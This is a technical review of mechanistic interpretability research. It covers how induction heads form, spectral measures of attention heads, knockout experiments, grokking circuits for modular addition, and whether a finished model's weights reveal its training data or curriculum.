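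One way to test the link would be to knock out all the induction heads together in both the ordinary and the altered model. If the difference in in-context learning disappeared, that would show it depends on those heads in the finished models. Making the heads develop during the altered training as they do in ordinary training would test whether they were needed for the difference to develop. Chen and colleagues used knockouts to check the heads' role in copying, not to separate these paths.

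The same problem limits what Hapax can show. Its rule excludes every repeated pair, including common ones such as "of the", which a model can predict without copying. It also shifts the training signal towards new combinations of words. That might improve abstractive learning enough to hide some harm caused by weakening the induction heads. The similar averages therefore don't prove that induction heads contribute nothing in an ordinary model.

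To control for the smaller number of training tokens, Şahin and colleagues trained another model with the same share of tokens excluded at random. At step 5,000, its loss was 2.70, close to the ordinary model's 2.67 and well below the Hapax model's 3.76. The Hapax model's higher loss therefore depends mainly on which tokens were excluded rather than how many. But the control run stopped at that step, so it can't show how random exclusion would have affected the final task scores.

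Knockouts in the finished models show that different training data can make a model depend less on its strongest previous-token heads. Removing the two strongest lowered the ordinary model's accuracy nearly to zero, while the Hapax model's accuracy fell more gradually as the researchers removed more of these heads. A researcher who had only the ordinary model might wrongly conclude that in-context learning requires a couple of strong previous-token heads.

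### Different data, the same head

Data can be redundant in the same way as heads. Suppose a corpus contains enough LaTeX to produce an induction head, and enough XML to produce it too. The head will still form if a researcher removes either one and retrains, but not if they remove both. A researcher who tested only the LaTeX might wrongly conclude that it contributed nothing. Even when removing some text does prevent a head from forming, other text in its place might have produced the same head.

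Chen and colleagues had a language model extract about 900 templates from the 2,000 most influential sequences for Pythia-14M and write programs that generate new text from the templates. Adding this synthetic text raised the induction score at the end of the formation period by 10 to 16% in all four Pythia models. The induction head therefore doesn't need the original documents to form, and Aoyama and colleagues' artificial sequences show that it doesn't need meaningful text either.

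Models trained on the same data can also learn different mechanisms. Wang and Murfet trained transformers to recognise balanced brackets, a task where two algorithms fit the training data. Changing the weight of examples that distinguish between the algorithms changed how often models learned each one. Researchers can measure this kind of change in probability only by training with several seeds. Chen and colleagues kept Pythia's original seed for each model size, so they measured the effect of the selected text only in those runs, and it could be larger or smaller with other seeds.

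## Spectral patterns and what knockouts add to them

Retraining a model for every question about its data or seed takes much more compute than calculating a few numbers from each saved checkpoint and looking for signs that something new has formed. Some of these numbers summarise a spectrum, which is a list of a matrix's singular values, a graph's eigenvalues or a signal's frequencies. Researchers can compute a spectrum without removing anything from the model, but it only describes a component. They still need a knockout to find out whether any behaviour depends on that component.

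### Spectra of outputs, attention and weights

To get the spectrum of a head's output, a researcher runs the model on many prompts, records the head's output vector at one position in each, and stacks the vectors into a matrix $M$ with one row per prompt. The singular values $\sigma_i$ of $M$ measure how far its rows extend in each of several perpendicular directions. Squaring each one and dividing by the sum of the squares gives that direction's share of the energy, $p_i$. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* defines the participation ratio as the exponential of the entropy of these shares:

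$$\mathrm{PR}=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Big),\qquad p_i=\frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j\sigma_j^2}.$$

The ratio is 1 if the output points the same way on every prompt, and 20 if its energy spreads evenly over 20 directions.

Participation ratio is usually defined as $1/\sum_i p_i^2$, which differs from Xu's definition. The two agree when the shares are equal, but shares of 0.9 and 0.1 give 1.38 by Xu's definition and 1.22 by the usual one. The gap is larger when a little energy spreads over many directions. If 31 directions divide the 0.1 equally, the values are 1.95 and 1.23. Xu's version is therefore more sensitive to faint variation, and its values aren't comparable with those in papers that use the usual formula.

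The ratio also depends on things that have little to do with what a head contributes. Multiplying all of a head's outputs by 100 leaves the ratio unchanged, so a head with a tiny output can have a high ratio. The definition doesn't subtract the head's average output, so a large fixed part of the output keeps the ratio low. Suppose the fixed part has an energy of 100 and the output also varies in 20 other directions, each with an energy of 1. The ratio is then 2.6. If the fixed part disappeared, the ratio would rise to 20, although the head would carry no more information about the text.

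Two heads that do the same thing can have different ratios. For example, a head that outputs two numbers which vary equally and independently has a ratio of 2. Multiplying the value weights for the first number by 3 and dividing the matching row of the output projection by 3 lowers the ratio to 1.38. The head still writes the same vectors into the residual stream, so every knockout gives the same result.

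An attention pattern has a spectrum too, if we treat it as a graph with tokens as nodes and attention weights as edges. Attention runs from later tokens to earlier ones, so the researcher first has to discard the direction, for instance by averaging the weights both ways. The graph's Laplacian matrix has each token's total edge weight on the diagonal and minus the weight of each edge elsewhere. For three tokens in a row, with edges of weight 1, it is

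$$L=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1&0\\-1&2&-1\\0&-1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Its eigenvalues are 0, 1 and 3. The smallest is always 0, and the second-smallest, called the algebraic connectivity, measures how well connected the graph is.

| Three tokens, edges of weight 1 | Eigenvalues | Algebraic connectivity |
|---|---|---|
| Triangle, every pair joined | 0, 3, 3 | 3 |
| Path, two edges | 0, 1, 3 | 1 |
| One pair joined, one token alone | 0, 0, 2 | 0 |

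High connectivity doesn't mean a head is doing something useful. On ten tokens, a previous-token head produces a path with a connectivity of 0.10. An attention sink joins every token to the first one, which produces a star with a connectivity of 1, yet induction relies on the previous-token head. On three tokens the two heads have the same connectivity, because both graphs are paths.

The stable rank, a common summary of a weight matrix's spectrum, is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. Singular values of 3 and 1 give a stable rank of 1.11. Xu compared the stable rank of each head's block of the output projection with the participation ratio for the 640 heads of Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE. Heads with more varied outputs tended to have blocks of higher stable rank, but the rank correlation was only 0.32. No weight measure had a correlation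 above 0.29 in absolute value with how strongly a head attended in the induction pattern, so the spectrum of a head's weights is a poor guide to whether it does induction.

### From a ranking to a knockout

*Spectral Probe-Circuits* combines a spectral ranking with an attention screen and a group knockout. It ranks head $h$ by how long and how far its participation ratio stayed above 1 during training:

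$$I(h)=\sum_t\max(\mathrm{PR}_{h,t}-1,\,0)\;\Delta\log(\text{tokens}_t).$$

Because of the logarithm, going from 1 to 2 billion tokens counts as much as going from 100 to 200 billion.

Ranking heads by the difference between their highest and lowest ratios would be simpler, but in Pythia models it wrongly puts first-layer heads at the top. These heads start with ratios of about 60 and fall to between 2 and 30 by the end of training. Their ratios start high because random weights spread attention over all positions, so the output varies with everything in the prompt. A head can therefore have a high ratio before it has learned anything.

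The screen then measures how much attention each head gives to the position the task requires, relative to a baseline that the paper describes as an even division of attention over the other positions. With that baseline, no score could exceed 255 on 256-token prompts with one target, yet the paper reports a previous-token score of 27,776. The program presumably divides by the attention that the other positions actually receive, which can be close to zero. The choice of formula makes little difference at the induction cutoff of 50, which a head reaches with about 20% of its attention on the target under the first formula and 16% under the second.

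In a 124-million-parameter model with GPT-2's architecture, zeroing the six heads with the highest spectral ranking lowered induction accuracy from 16.1% to 0.85%. Zeroing six random heads lowered it to 10.6%. Only three of the six top-ranked heads were induction heads. Removing any one of these lowered accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points, while removing any one of the other three lowered it by at most 1 point.

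The ranking did worse on Pythia-410M, where removing the top six heads lowered accuracy only from 3.7% to 2.1%. Screening all 384 heads for the induction pattern found 11 candidates, and removing those lowered accuracy to zero. Only 3 of the 11 were among the top 30 in the spectral ranking. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* therefore treats the participation ratio as a general sign of specialised computation and uses the screen to find the heads for a particular task.

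### Six seeds and six sets of heads

The paper's most thorough test uses a 51-million-parameter model with eight layers of 16 heads, trained six times with different seeds. The training text consisted of simple stories, some of which contained a codeword that the model had to produce later in the text. For each seed, Xu flagged the heads whose participation ratios rose most sharply as the model learned to retrieve the codeword.

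| Seed | Flagged heads |
|---|---|
| 42 | L0H3, L0H6, L0H14, L0H15 |
| 271 | L6H1, L6H10, L7H9, L7H15 |
| 149 | L6H2, L6H5, L6H6, L6H7, L7H13 |
| 256 | L5H10, L6H2, L6H4, L7H6, L7H13 |
| 123 | L5H5, L6H5, L6H11, L7H2, L7H4, L7H13 |
| 314 | L5H7, L5H14, L5H15, L7H0, L7H5 |

In seed 42, the ratios of the four flagged heads rose from about 2 to between 22 and 25. A ratio near 2 suggests that a head reads much the same thing from every prompt. After the rise, these heads attended to the position where the codeword first appeared, so their output varied with the codeword.

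As described earlier, removing these four heads together cut accuracy from 0.843 to 0.151, while removing four others from the same layer left it at 0.847. The two knockouts did similar damage to ordinary text prediction, raising the loss from 1.706 to 1.823 for the flagged heads and 1.802 for the others, so the flagged heads weren't simply more important in general. This is strong evidence that retrieval in this model depends on them.

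The spectral measurement doesn't use the correct answers, and Xu describes it as working without labels. But Xu measured the ratio at the position where the model must produce the codeword, and looked for a rise while accuracy was improving. The rise would be harder to find without knowing which ability was forming, or when.

Some flagged heads recur across seeds, such as L7H13, which is in three of the six sets. Chance is enough to explain this, because a head's number has no meaning across seeds. The table contains five matches, counting one each time two seeds share a flagged head. We would expect 5.1 if we kept the number of flagged heads in each layer but chose them at random.

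### The unflagged heads in the second seed

The result for seed 271 is less tidy. At step 2,000 the model's accuracy was 0.526, and the knockouts gave these results:

| Heads removed in seed 271 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 0.526 |
| Its own flagged heads, in layers 6 and 7 | 0.273 |
| L0H3, L0H6, L0H14 and L0H15, flagged in seed 42 | 0.251 |
| Random heads from layers 6 and 7 | 0.518 |

In seed 271, knocking out four first-layer heads that the spectral measure had flagged only in seed 42 did as much damage as knocking out the heads it had flagged in seed 271 itself. The paper concludes that both seeds use these four heads in a common circuit. That would be a remarkable coincidence if the seeds also set different initial weights, because there are 1,820 ways to choose four of a layer's 16 heads and nothing about seed 42 makes its choice special in seed 271. The four heads are in effect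 an arbitrary sample from the first layer, so knocking out many other sets of first-layer heads would probably do similar damage.

The only random control used heads from layers 6 and 7. It is a fair comparison for the flagged heads and shows that they matter far more than their neighbours, but it doesn't show the effect of removing four random heads from the first layer. To test that, Xu would need to remove many random sets of four first-layer heads in seed 271 and measure both retrieval and the loss on ordinary text. If most sets lowered retrieval without much general damage, retrieval would depend broadly on the first layer. If they damaged performance generally, the result would mean only that later layers need intact input.

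In either case, the spectral measure missed something that retrieval depended on. It flags heads whose ratio rises, and a head that has passed on varied information since early in training may show no rise. The flagged heads in seed 271 may also have only narrowly qualified. Their ratios rose by 9 to 11, and the paper reports only that no first-layer head's ratio rose by more than 11. The flagged heads may therefore not have been as clearly separated from the rest as in seed 42, where the four flagged heads' ratios rose by at least 19.9 and the next-largest rise was 12.0.

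Other experiments confirm that first-layer controls need care. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, tested how three larger models continue sequences such as days of the week. In OLMo 1B, the five heads with the strongest attention pattern for this task were all in the first layer. Removing them lowered accuracy by 80.5 percentage points, but removing five random heads from that layer lowered it by 57.5 on average over ten draws. An earlier comparison with a single random draw had given 40.7, which exaggerated the difference between the chosen heads and others in the layer.

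A single random draw can also mislead in the opposite direction. In Pythia 1B, removing one random set of heads raised induction accuracy from 4.05% to 36.05%. When *Spectral Probe-Circuits* repeated this control with eight more draws, accuracy averaged 8.02% and ranged from 0.65% to 28.30%. Xu tried several explanations for the jump, but none held up.

### When the attention screen picks the wrong heads

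The screen can fail even where the controls are adequate. In *Pattern Selectivity*, Xu had three models choose between "Mary" and "John" and removed groups of heads with attention patterns known from GPT-2 small's circuit. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| Heads removed | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Heads that attend to the correct name | +7 | −17 | −18 |
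| Heads that attend to the repeated name | −33 | −32 | +1 |

All three models contain heads with each of these patterns, but a different group mattered most in each model. Pythia had the head that attended most selectively to the correct name, yet removing that head's group slightly improved the model's accuracy. Someone who saw only the attention patterns would probably have judged that group the most important.

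The OLMoE column also depends on the measure. The model's accuracy was only 58.6% because its top prediction often wasn't a name, but it ranked the correct name above the wrong one on 99.6% of prompts. Removing the heads that attend to the repeated name hardly changed accuracy but reduced the logit difference between the two names from 3.95 to 0.95.

Xu compares each effect with the average of ten random knockouts. For OLMoE's correct-name heads, the ratio is 34 to 1, the largest in the study. Ratios like this are unstable because the random knockouts averaged only −0.5 points, with a standard deviation of 5.1. The effect is 3.4 standard deviations from the control average. Pythia's repeated-name heads have a ratio of only 7.4 to 1, but their effect is 3.9 standard deviations from the control average. For OLMo's correct-name heads, the apparent effect of −17 points is weak evidence because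 it is less than one standard deviation from the control average.

Another task required the models to remember who lived where, as in "Alice lives in Paris. Bob lives in Rome. Alice lives in". Xu picked the five heads in Pythia 1B that attended most strongly to the right city. Removing all five raised accuracy from 49.0% to 86.4%, and removing any one of them also raised it. Four of the five were mainly attention sinks, so Xu excluded sinks and screened again. Removing the new set lowered accuracy by 16.2 points, which suggests that the second screen selected heads that helped with the task.

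The same correction, excluding sinks, failed on OLMo. All five heads originally selected there counted as sinks, but removing three of them one at a time lowered accuracy by 6 to 17 points. After Xu excluded sinks, the replacement set had almost no effect. No rule about attention patterns worked for both models, and only knockouts showed which heads helped, which interfered and which did neither.

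### Does the spectral rise come first?

A spectral measure would be more useful for studying training if it gave early warning of a new ability. In the checkpoint study, Xu reports that the participation ratio of every final induction head examined was already elevated by the time the head passed the induction cutoff. The worked example is L4H4, the strongest induction head in Pythia 1B.

| Tokens seen (billions) | Participation ratio | Induction score |
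|---|---|---|
| 0.134 | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| 0.536 | 27.4 | 0.2 |
| 1.07 | 13.2 | 3.9 |
| 6.29 | 48.1 | 171.8 |
| 300 | 28.3 | 181.6 |

Xu divides 6.29 billion tokens by 0.536 billion and reports that the ratio rose about 12 times as early as the induction score. But these dates, like Xu's others, are known only to within an interval. The ratio rose between 0.134 and 0.536 billion tokens, and the score crossed 50 between 1.07 and 6.29 billion. The lead could therefore be anything from a factor of 2 (1.07/0.536) to a factor of 47 (6.29/0.134).

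One head had already reached a score of 125 by step 1,000, or about 2.1 billion tokens. If that head was L4H4, the lead was at most a factor of 16.

The comparison also dates the participation ratio from its first large rise, but the induction score from when it passes a high cutoff. The induction score was already 3.9 by 1.07 billion tokens, while 99% of scores for randomly chosen target positions stayed below about 2 at the checkpoints where Xu tested this. If both measures are dated from their first clear rise, the induction score starts rising between 0.536 and 1.07 billion tokens, and the participation ratio leads by a factor of between 1 and 8. L4H4's ratio probably rose first, but the data are also compatible with almost no lead.

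There is less evidence for other heads. Previous-token heads showed no lead on Xu's checkpoints. At least one of OLMoE's final induction heads had passed the cutoff by the first public checkpoint, so an earlier spectral rise can't be observed. In the small codeword model, the ratios of seed 42's heads had peaked or nearly peaked by step 800, but *Spectral Probe-Circuits* gives two accuracies for that step, 0.5 in its description of the learning curve and 0.982 as the starting point for its knockout results. If accuracy was 0.5, the spectral rise was ahead of the ability, but if it was 0.982, both were complete at about the same time.

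Xu also chose heads that ended up doing induction and traced their ratios back through training, which doesn't show how often a head's ratio rises without induction following. Many heads' ratios rise for other reasons. In the 124-million-parameter model, 28 of the 30 top-ranked heads had a recognisable attention pattern, but only five were induction heads. The ratios of those five first passed 15 at step 840 on average, compared with step 1,556 for the nine previous-token heads. If the heads began to work at these steps, induction would seem to come before the previous-token heads it usually depends on. A better test of prediction would flag every head whose ratio had risen by some early checkpoint and count how many later became induction heads.

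The ratio might rise early because Xu's prompts consist of random tokens, so a head that attends to almost anything that differs between prompts, including the current token, will have a varied output. At 0.536 billion tokens, L4H4's output had become varied, but the head paid less attention to the induction target than uniform attention would give it, so the variation evidently came from something other than induction. That earlier behaviour may have been a step towards induction, or the head may have later lost it.

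Knocking out L4H4 at this checkpoint would show whether the model was already using its output, but not whether the varied output helped induction to form. To test that, an experimenter could restrict the head's output to one or two directions during the early rise, then lift the restriction and see whether induction forms later than usual. The restriction would have to end before induction normally begins. An induction head's output must vary with the token it copies, so a longer restriction would prevent induction directly, without testing whether the earlier variation helped.

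### Removing part of a spectrum

Instead of removing a head that a spectrum has flagged, a researcher can remove part of the spectrum itself. Any weight matrix $W$ is a sum of separate pieces, one for each singular value, so its effect on an input $x$ is

$$Wx=\sum_i\sigma_i\,(v_i\cdot x)\,u_i.$$

Each piece takes the component of $x$ along $v_i$, multiplies it by $\sigma_i$ and outputs the result in the direction $u_i$. Setting the singular value $\sigma_i$ to zero removes that piece and leaves the others unchanged.

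*Small Singular Values Matter* (2024) uses random matrix theory to analyze transformer weights, and argues against assuming that the largest singular values matter most and the smallest are noise. A small singular value could be important because its contribution to the output also depends on how much of the input lies along its direction. If $\sigma_1=10$ but the input has only 0.1 along $v_1$, the contribution has length 1. If $\sigma_2=1$ and the input has 5 along $v_2$, the contribution has length 5. Removing $\sigma_2$ would then change the output more than removing $\sigma_1$.

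Comparing a weight matrix's singular values with those of a random matrix can suggest which ones training has changed, because the weights start out random. Removing those singular values from the trained model tests whether its predictions depend on them. A suitable control removes the same number of singular values from a part of the spectrum that still looks random. Neither the comparison nor the removal identifies which training examples or stage of training produced the change.

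The most complete example of a spectral knockout is in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, where sums wrap around to 0 after 112, so 100 + 20 gives 7. The model soon memorised the 30% of possible pairs it was trained on, but it failed on the rest until about 10,000 passes through the training data, when its accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. This delayed generalisation is called grokking.

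Wrapping around makes the numbers 0 to 112 resemble the marks on a clock face. The model represents each number $a$ by $\cos(w_ka)$ and $\sin(w_ka)$, where $w_k=2\pi k/113$, for a few values of $k$. It then uses the identities for the sine and cosine of a sum, such as

$$\cos(w_k(a+b))=\cos(w_ka)\cos(w_kb)-\sin(w_ka)\sin(w_kb),$$

and gives each possible answer $c$ a score that includes $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$. This is largest when $c$ is the correct sum.

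One frequency wouldn't separate the answers well. At $k=14$, an answer that is wrong by 8 gets a cosine of 0.998, almost the same as the correct answer's 1, but at $k=35$ it gets −0.990. Adding the cosines from several frequencies therefore gives the correct answer a much higher total than the wrong ones.

A Fourier transform of the model's weights shows which frequencies it uses. Its input weights had substantial energy at six frequencies, but the later parts of the model made significant use of only five: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Removing these five reduced performance to chance, so they are necessary in the sense used for heads. Removing all the others slightly improved performance. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the model's scores with the best-fitting sum of cosines at the five frequencies, its loss on unseen pairs fell from $2.4\times10^{-7}$ to $4.7\times10^{-8}$.

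The proposed algorithm predicts which frequencies should matter, what functions the neurons should compute and how the model should combine them. Nanda and colleagues checked each of these predictions as well as the effect of the knockout. These checks provide better evidence about what the model computes than a participation ratio and a head knockout can.

Nanda and colleagues also ran the knockouts throughout training. The restricted loss is the loss after removing every frequency except the five key ones, and the excluded loss is the loss after removing only those five. Both changed gradually before accuracy on unseen pairs jumped. They conclude that the model first memorised the training pairs, then built the general mechanism while memorisation still hid its effect, and finally lost the memorised solution. The jump came in this last stage, after the general mechanism had formed.

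These measures track how much the model depends on a known mechanism, which the participation ratio does not. But a researcher has to know the mechanism first, and Nanda and colleagues took the key frequencies from the trained model. A frequency that the model relied on early and later dropped would not count as key, much as knocking out the final induction heads misses the heads that performed induction earlier in training. The best measure also depends on the operation. According to *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024), the number of dominant frequencies tracks progress well on modular addition, while the balance between sines and cosines works better for multiplication.

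The task alone does not determine which mechanism a network learns. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes later work in which changing the training settings made networks learn different circuits for the same sums. A frequency knockout can show which circuit a network has, but finding out which setting was responsible requires training more networks.

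Nanda and colleagues did change one such setting, weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every training step. Without regularisation of this kind, the model did not generalise. This result supports a causal claim about training, which the frequency knockouts alone could not. It still doesn't show that concentrating on a few frequencies caused the model to generalise, because weight decay acts on every weight in the network. A more direct test would block the five key frequencies from the start of training. If the model generalised just as soon by using five others, the original five would be necessary for the finished model but not for learning to add.

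## Inferring training data and history from a finished model

Many developers release a model's weights but not its training data or intermediate checkpoints. Outsiders can't retrain such a model with part of its data removed, or observe its attention heads forming during training. To find out what data it learned from, they have to infer this from the finished model.

### Many histories, one circuit

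Suppose a researcher finds a circuit $C$ in a model's weights. The training histories (data $D$, seed $s$, architecture $a$ and optimiser settings $o$) that could have produced it are

$$\mathcal H(C)=\{(D,s,a,o): C\text{ appears in }\mathrm{Train}(D,s,a,o)\}.$$

Finding $C$ establishes anything that all of these histories have in common, such as a large share of code in $D$. If their data have nothing in common, we can't learn anything about the data from $C$. Most cases probably lie in between, where $C$ makes some histories more likely than others. Statisticians call this an identification problem. A quantity is identifiable if only one value of it could have produced the observations.

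Very many training histories can produce induction heads. LaTeX was among the most influential text for Pythia's induction heads, but Aoyama and colleagues also produced such heads with sequences of meaningless tokens. Finding an induction head is therefore almost no evidence that a model was trained on LaTeX.

Conversely, if one dataset can lead to different circuits, two models with different circuits may have been trained on the same data.

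### One dataset, two algorithms

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed this with small networks that add numbers modulo 59. The networks they analysed in most detail arrange the numbers around circles, as does the modular addition model that Nanda and colleagues studied. A network can compute the right answer from this arrangement in at least two ways.

The Clock algorithm, which Nanda and colleagues had found, adds the two angles. The Pizza algorithm takes the midpoint of the two points and finds which line through the centre it lies on. On an ordinary clock face, 1 + 3 and 12 + 4 both come to 4, and both midpoints lie on the line through the centre and 2. The method breaks down when the numbers are opposite each other, because the midpoint is then always the centre. For example, 1 + 7 is 8 and 2 + 8 is 10, but both pairs have the same midpoint.

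As before, Clock gives each possible answer $c$ the score $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, now with $w_k=2\pi k/59$. Pizza multiplies this score by an extra factor:

$$Q_{\text{Pizza}}=\Big|\cos\frac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\Big|\cos(w_k(a+b-c)).$$

For $k=1$, the extra factor in the Pizza formula is 1 when $a=b$ and only 0.03 when they differ by 29. The algorithms are easy to tell apart because only Pizza's score for the correct answer depends on the difference between the inputs. In one network, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the scores from a single circle, and the Clock formula explained about 75%. That network got 32.8% of sums right using one circle and 91.4% using three, so each circle helps with inputs that the others handle poorly.

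The algorithm a network learned depended largely on its architecture. Clock has to multiply its inputs, which attention can do, while Pizza needs only absolute values, which an MLP can easily compute. Zhong and colleagues blended each head's attention with constant attention in varying proportions. Networks with little real attention learned Pizza and those with more learned Clock, with a sharp transition between the two. Wider networks needed more attention to learn Clock. All the networks in this comparison added unseen pairs perfectly. Some seemed to combine the two algorithms, and about two thirds of the one-layer networks that Zhong and colleagues trained didn't use circles at all.

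Models trained on the same data learned different algorithms, Clock in some and Pizza in others, so finding a different algorithm in each of two models would not show that their data had differed. The algorithm was some evidence of a model's history, but mostly of its width and amount of attention, which anyone with the finished model can check directly.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* argues that these are two versions of the same algorithm, because both carry out an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. Each group of neurons narrows the answer down to some roughly evenly spaced candidates, and combining the groups leaves one. This may well be the better description of what the networks share, but a description that fits more networks can tell us less about how any one of them formed.

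### One network, many circuits

All this assumes that the researcher knows which circuit the network has. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption on networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The researchers ran every possible sub-network on its own, and 85 computed XOR perfectly. They then interpreted the neurons in each as logic gates, such as AND or OR, and found an average of 536 interpretations per sub-network that fitted its activations.

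They also worked in the reverse order, starting with a candidate algorithm and searching for neurons that respond to interventions as the algorithm's intermediate steps should. They tried only two algorithms on this network and found perfect matches for both, 159 in total.

Increasing the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but many remained.

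These are different explanations of the same weights, so the experiment doesn't show that different histories lead to the same network. But someone who infers a circuit from the weights, and then a history from the circuit, can go wrong at either step. Méloux and colleagues accept that large language models may behave differently from such tiny networks. Their circuit test checks only whether a sub-network is sufficient. Also checking which neurons the full network needs would probably rule out some of the 85 circuits.

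They also consider a pragmatic reply, that several explanations are fine if each helps people predict or control the model. This is reasonable for someone who wants to repair a model, since two incompatible explanations could both lead to a repair that works. But it doesn't help someone who wants to infer how the model was trained. A developer either trained a model mostly on code or didn't, and an explanation that predicts the model's behaviour perfectly can still be wrong about that.

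### What static analysis can establish

In The Gradient's *Interpretability Creationism* (2023), Naomi Saphra criticises researchers who explain a model from its final checkpoint alone. She compares trained models to evolved organisms. A structure in a model may have lost its original function, as the human tailbone has, or it may be a side effect of training that never had a function. It may also have formed only because other structures formed earlier. The early induction heads that Xu found in Pythia 1B, which later became attention sinks, fit the tailbone comparison well.

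In another example, from Saphra's own research, her co-authors had fine-tuned text classifiers with many seeds and found that the models fell into clusters that generalised differently. They suspected that the runs had become trapped in separate regions of the loss surface, but the models in one cluster might just have been slower, and would have joined the other with more training. The researchers couldn't tell which from the finished models. Checkpoints showed that models near the centre of either cluster became more firmly part of it over time, although some others moved to the better cluster.

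The best argument for static analysis is that many questions aren't about a model's training history. A model's behaviour depends on its weights and its input, however the weights came about. An engineer who wants to know whether removing a head will stop a model from copying names can find out from the finished model. Saphra accepts this for simple claims, such as that a neuron responds to a certain property of the text. She also points out that observing training can't establish causes without interventions. Her advice to repeat an analysis at several checkpoints is easy to follow only if the developer has released them.

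Some facts about training survive in the weights. Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, gave the weights of small networks to Claude Opus 5.5, a language model, and asked what the networks had learned to do. Claude recognised all ten untrained networks as untrained. In one experiment, Kundu padded the networks' inputs with extra numbers that were always zero. The weights on such an input receive no gradient, so they keep their pattern from initialisation. Claude noticed this pattern in one network, counted six inputs in use, and correctly named the control task the network had learned. In this experiment's 28 runs on trained networks, Claude was right in all seven where it mentioned padding or unused inputs and wrong in the other 21.

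Claude was much worse at identifying a model's training text than at finding its induction head. Kundu trained three small transformers, one each on Python code, Japanese in Latin letters and English, then removed the parts that link the vectors to particular characters. Claude could do calculations on the remaining weights but couldn't run the model. Its answers included the right induction head in all 15 attempts, but they always gave the training language as English, which was correct only for the five attempts on the English model. The weights may still contain the answer, because according to Kundu, an earlier study of other networks using OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got the language right six times out of six. Still, Claude's attempts show that it's possible to find a model's induction head without knowing or learning what kind of text the model was trained on.

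### A drop in connectivity on English passives

*Spectral Archaeology* (Noël, 2026) claims that a finished model's attention patterns can reveal its curriculum, meaning the kinds of data a developer used and when. Noël treats each layer's attention, averaged over heads, as a graph of tokens, calculates the graph's algebraic connectivity, $\lambda_2$, and compares active sentences with passive ones. Noël chose the passive because he expected models trained on code and textbook-style synthetic text to handle it poorly.

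In Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, connectivity in layer 2 was 0.90 on active English sentences and 0.14 on passive ones. On passive sentences, it reached a minimum of 0.08 in layer 3 and recovered by layer 6. Noël reports a 91% reduction, comparing the highest active value with the lowest passive one. Within layer 2, the drop is 84%. In the other nine languages he tested, Phi-3's average change over layers 2 to 5 was at most 0.06. The Llama, Mistral and Qwen models showed no comparable drop in any language.

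The other Phi models gave these results for English:

| Model | Released | Connectivity, active sentences | Change on passive sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-1.5 | September 2023 | 0.25 | about 0 |
| Phi-2 | December 2023 | 0.20 to 0.30 | about 0 |
| Phi-3-mini | April 2024 | 0.90 | −0.76 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | August 2024 | 0.88 | −0.74 |
| Phi-4 | December 2024 | 0.30 | +0.01 |

Noël infers that the drop is a lasting effect of the switch from Phi-2's code-heavy curriculum to Phi-3's multilingual chat curriculum. On this account, the earlier models had no drop because their English connectivity was already low, and Phi-4 had overcome the problem. But another table in the paper lists Phi-2's English connectivity as 0.94. If that figure is right, Phi-2's connectivity was high, so low connectivity cannot explain why it had no drop.

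The size of the drop is also uncertain. In a separate test of sentence length, ordinary passives lowered connectivity by only 0.18. The main text gives 200 sentence pairs per language, but an appendix gives 20. A drop of 0.76 would probably be visible with either number, but small differences between languages would be much less certain with 20. One example pair, "The author translated the account" and "The account had been evaluated by the electrician", differs in meaning and length as well as voice. Length can affect connectivity, but it wouldn't easily explain why connectivity dropped so much only in Phi-3 and Phi-3.5.

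The published values can't come from the published formula, either. In these models a token attends only to itself and to earlier tokens, so no other token attends to the last one. The last token's attention to earlier tokens adds up to at most 1, and averaging the two directions halves this. A graph's algebraic connectivity is at most $n/(n-1)$ times the smallest total edge weight of any token, so for a sentence of $n$ tokens

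$$\lambda_2\le\frac{n}{2(n-1)}.$$

For eight tokens the limit is 0.57, well below 0.90. Noël's program may have scaled the graph differently, and he reports that other versions of the Laplacian give the same pattern of increases and decreases. The drop may therefore be real, but applying the formula as written would give different numbers.

Even if we accept the drop, the models differ in more than their curriculum. They grew from 1.3 billion parameters in Phi-1.5 to 2.7 billion in Phi-2, 3.8 billion in Phi-3-mini and 14 billion in Phi-4. The Phi-3 and Phi-3.5 versions were also instruction-tuned, which Noël associates with lower connectivity. Comparisons with Llama, Mistral and Qwen add differences in architecture and tokenization.

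Tokenization may strongly affect connectivity. In the best-controlled experiment in the paper, Noël gave Phi-4 the same 30 Japanese sentences in Japanese script and in Latin letters. Connectivity was 0.78 in Japanese script and 0.25 in Latin letters, the same as for English translations. The model and the meaning were the same, so the difference came from how the text was written. This is good evidence about Phi-4's attention, but it makes connectivity less convincing as evidence of a model's training curriculum, since a different tokenizer alone could change connectivity.

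### Knocking out and repairing layer 2

Noël also used knockouts to look for the source of the drop. Removing all of layer 2 from Phi-3 lowered connectivity on active sentences to about 0.14, the value for passive ones. He then ranked the layer's heads by how strongly connectivity responded to small changes in their attention. Knocking out the ten highest-ranked heads left connectivity at 0.15, compared with 0.20 for ten random heads.

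The argument is close to circular. Noël chose the heads for their effect on connectivity and then judged them by that same effect, so the result mainly confirms that the ranking works. Some of the fall in connectivity may even be automatic. If the knockout sets a head's attention to zero, the graph loses edge weight, which can never raise its connectivity.

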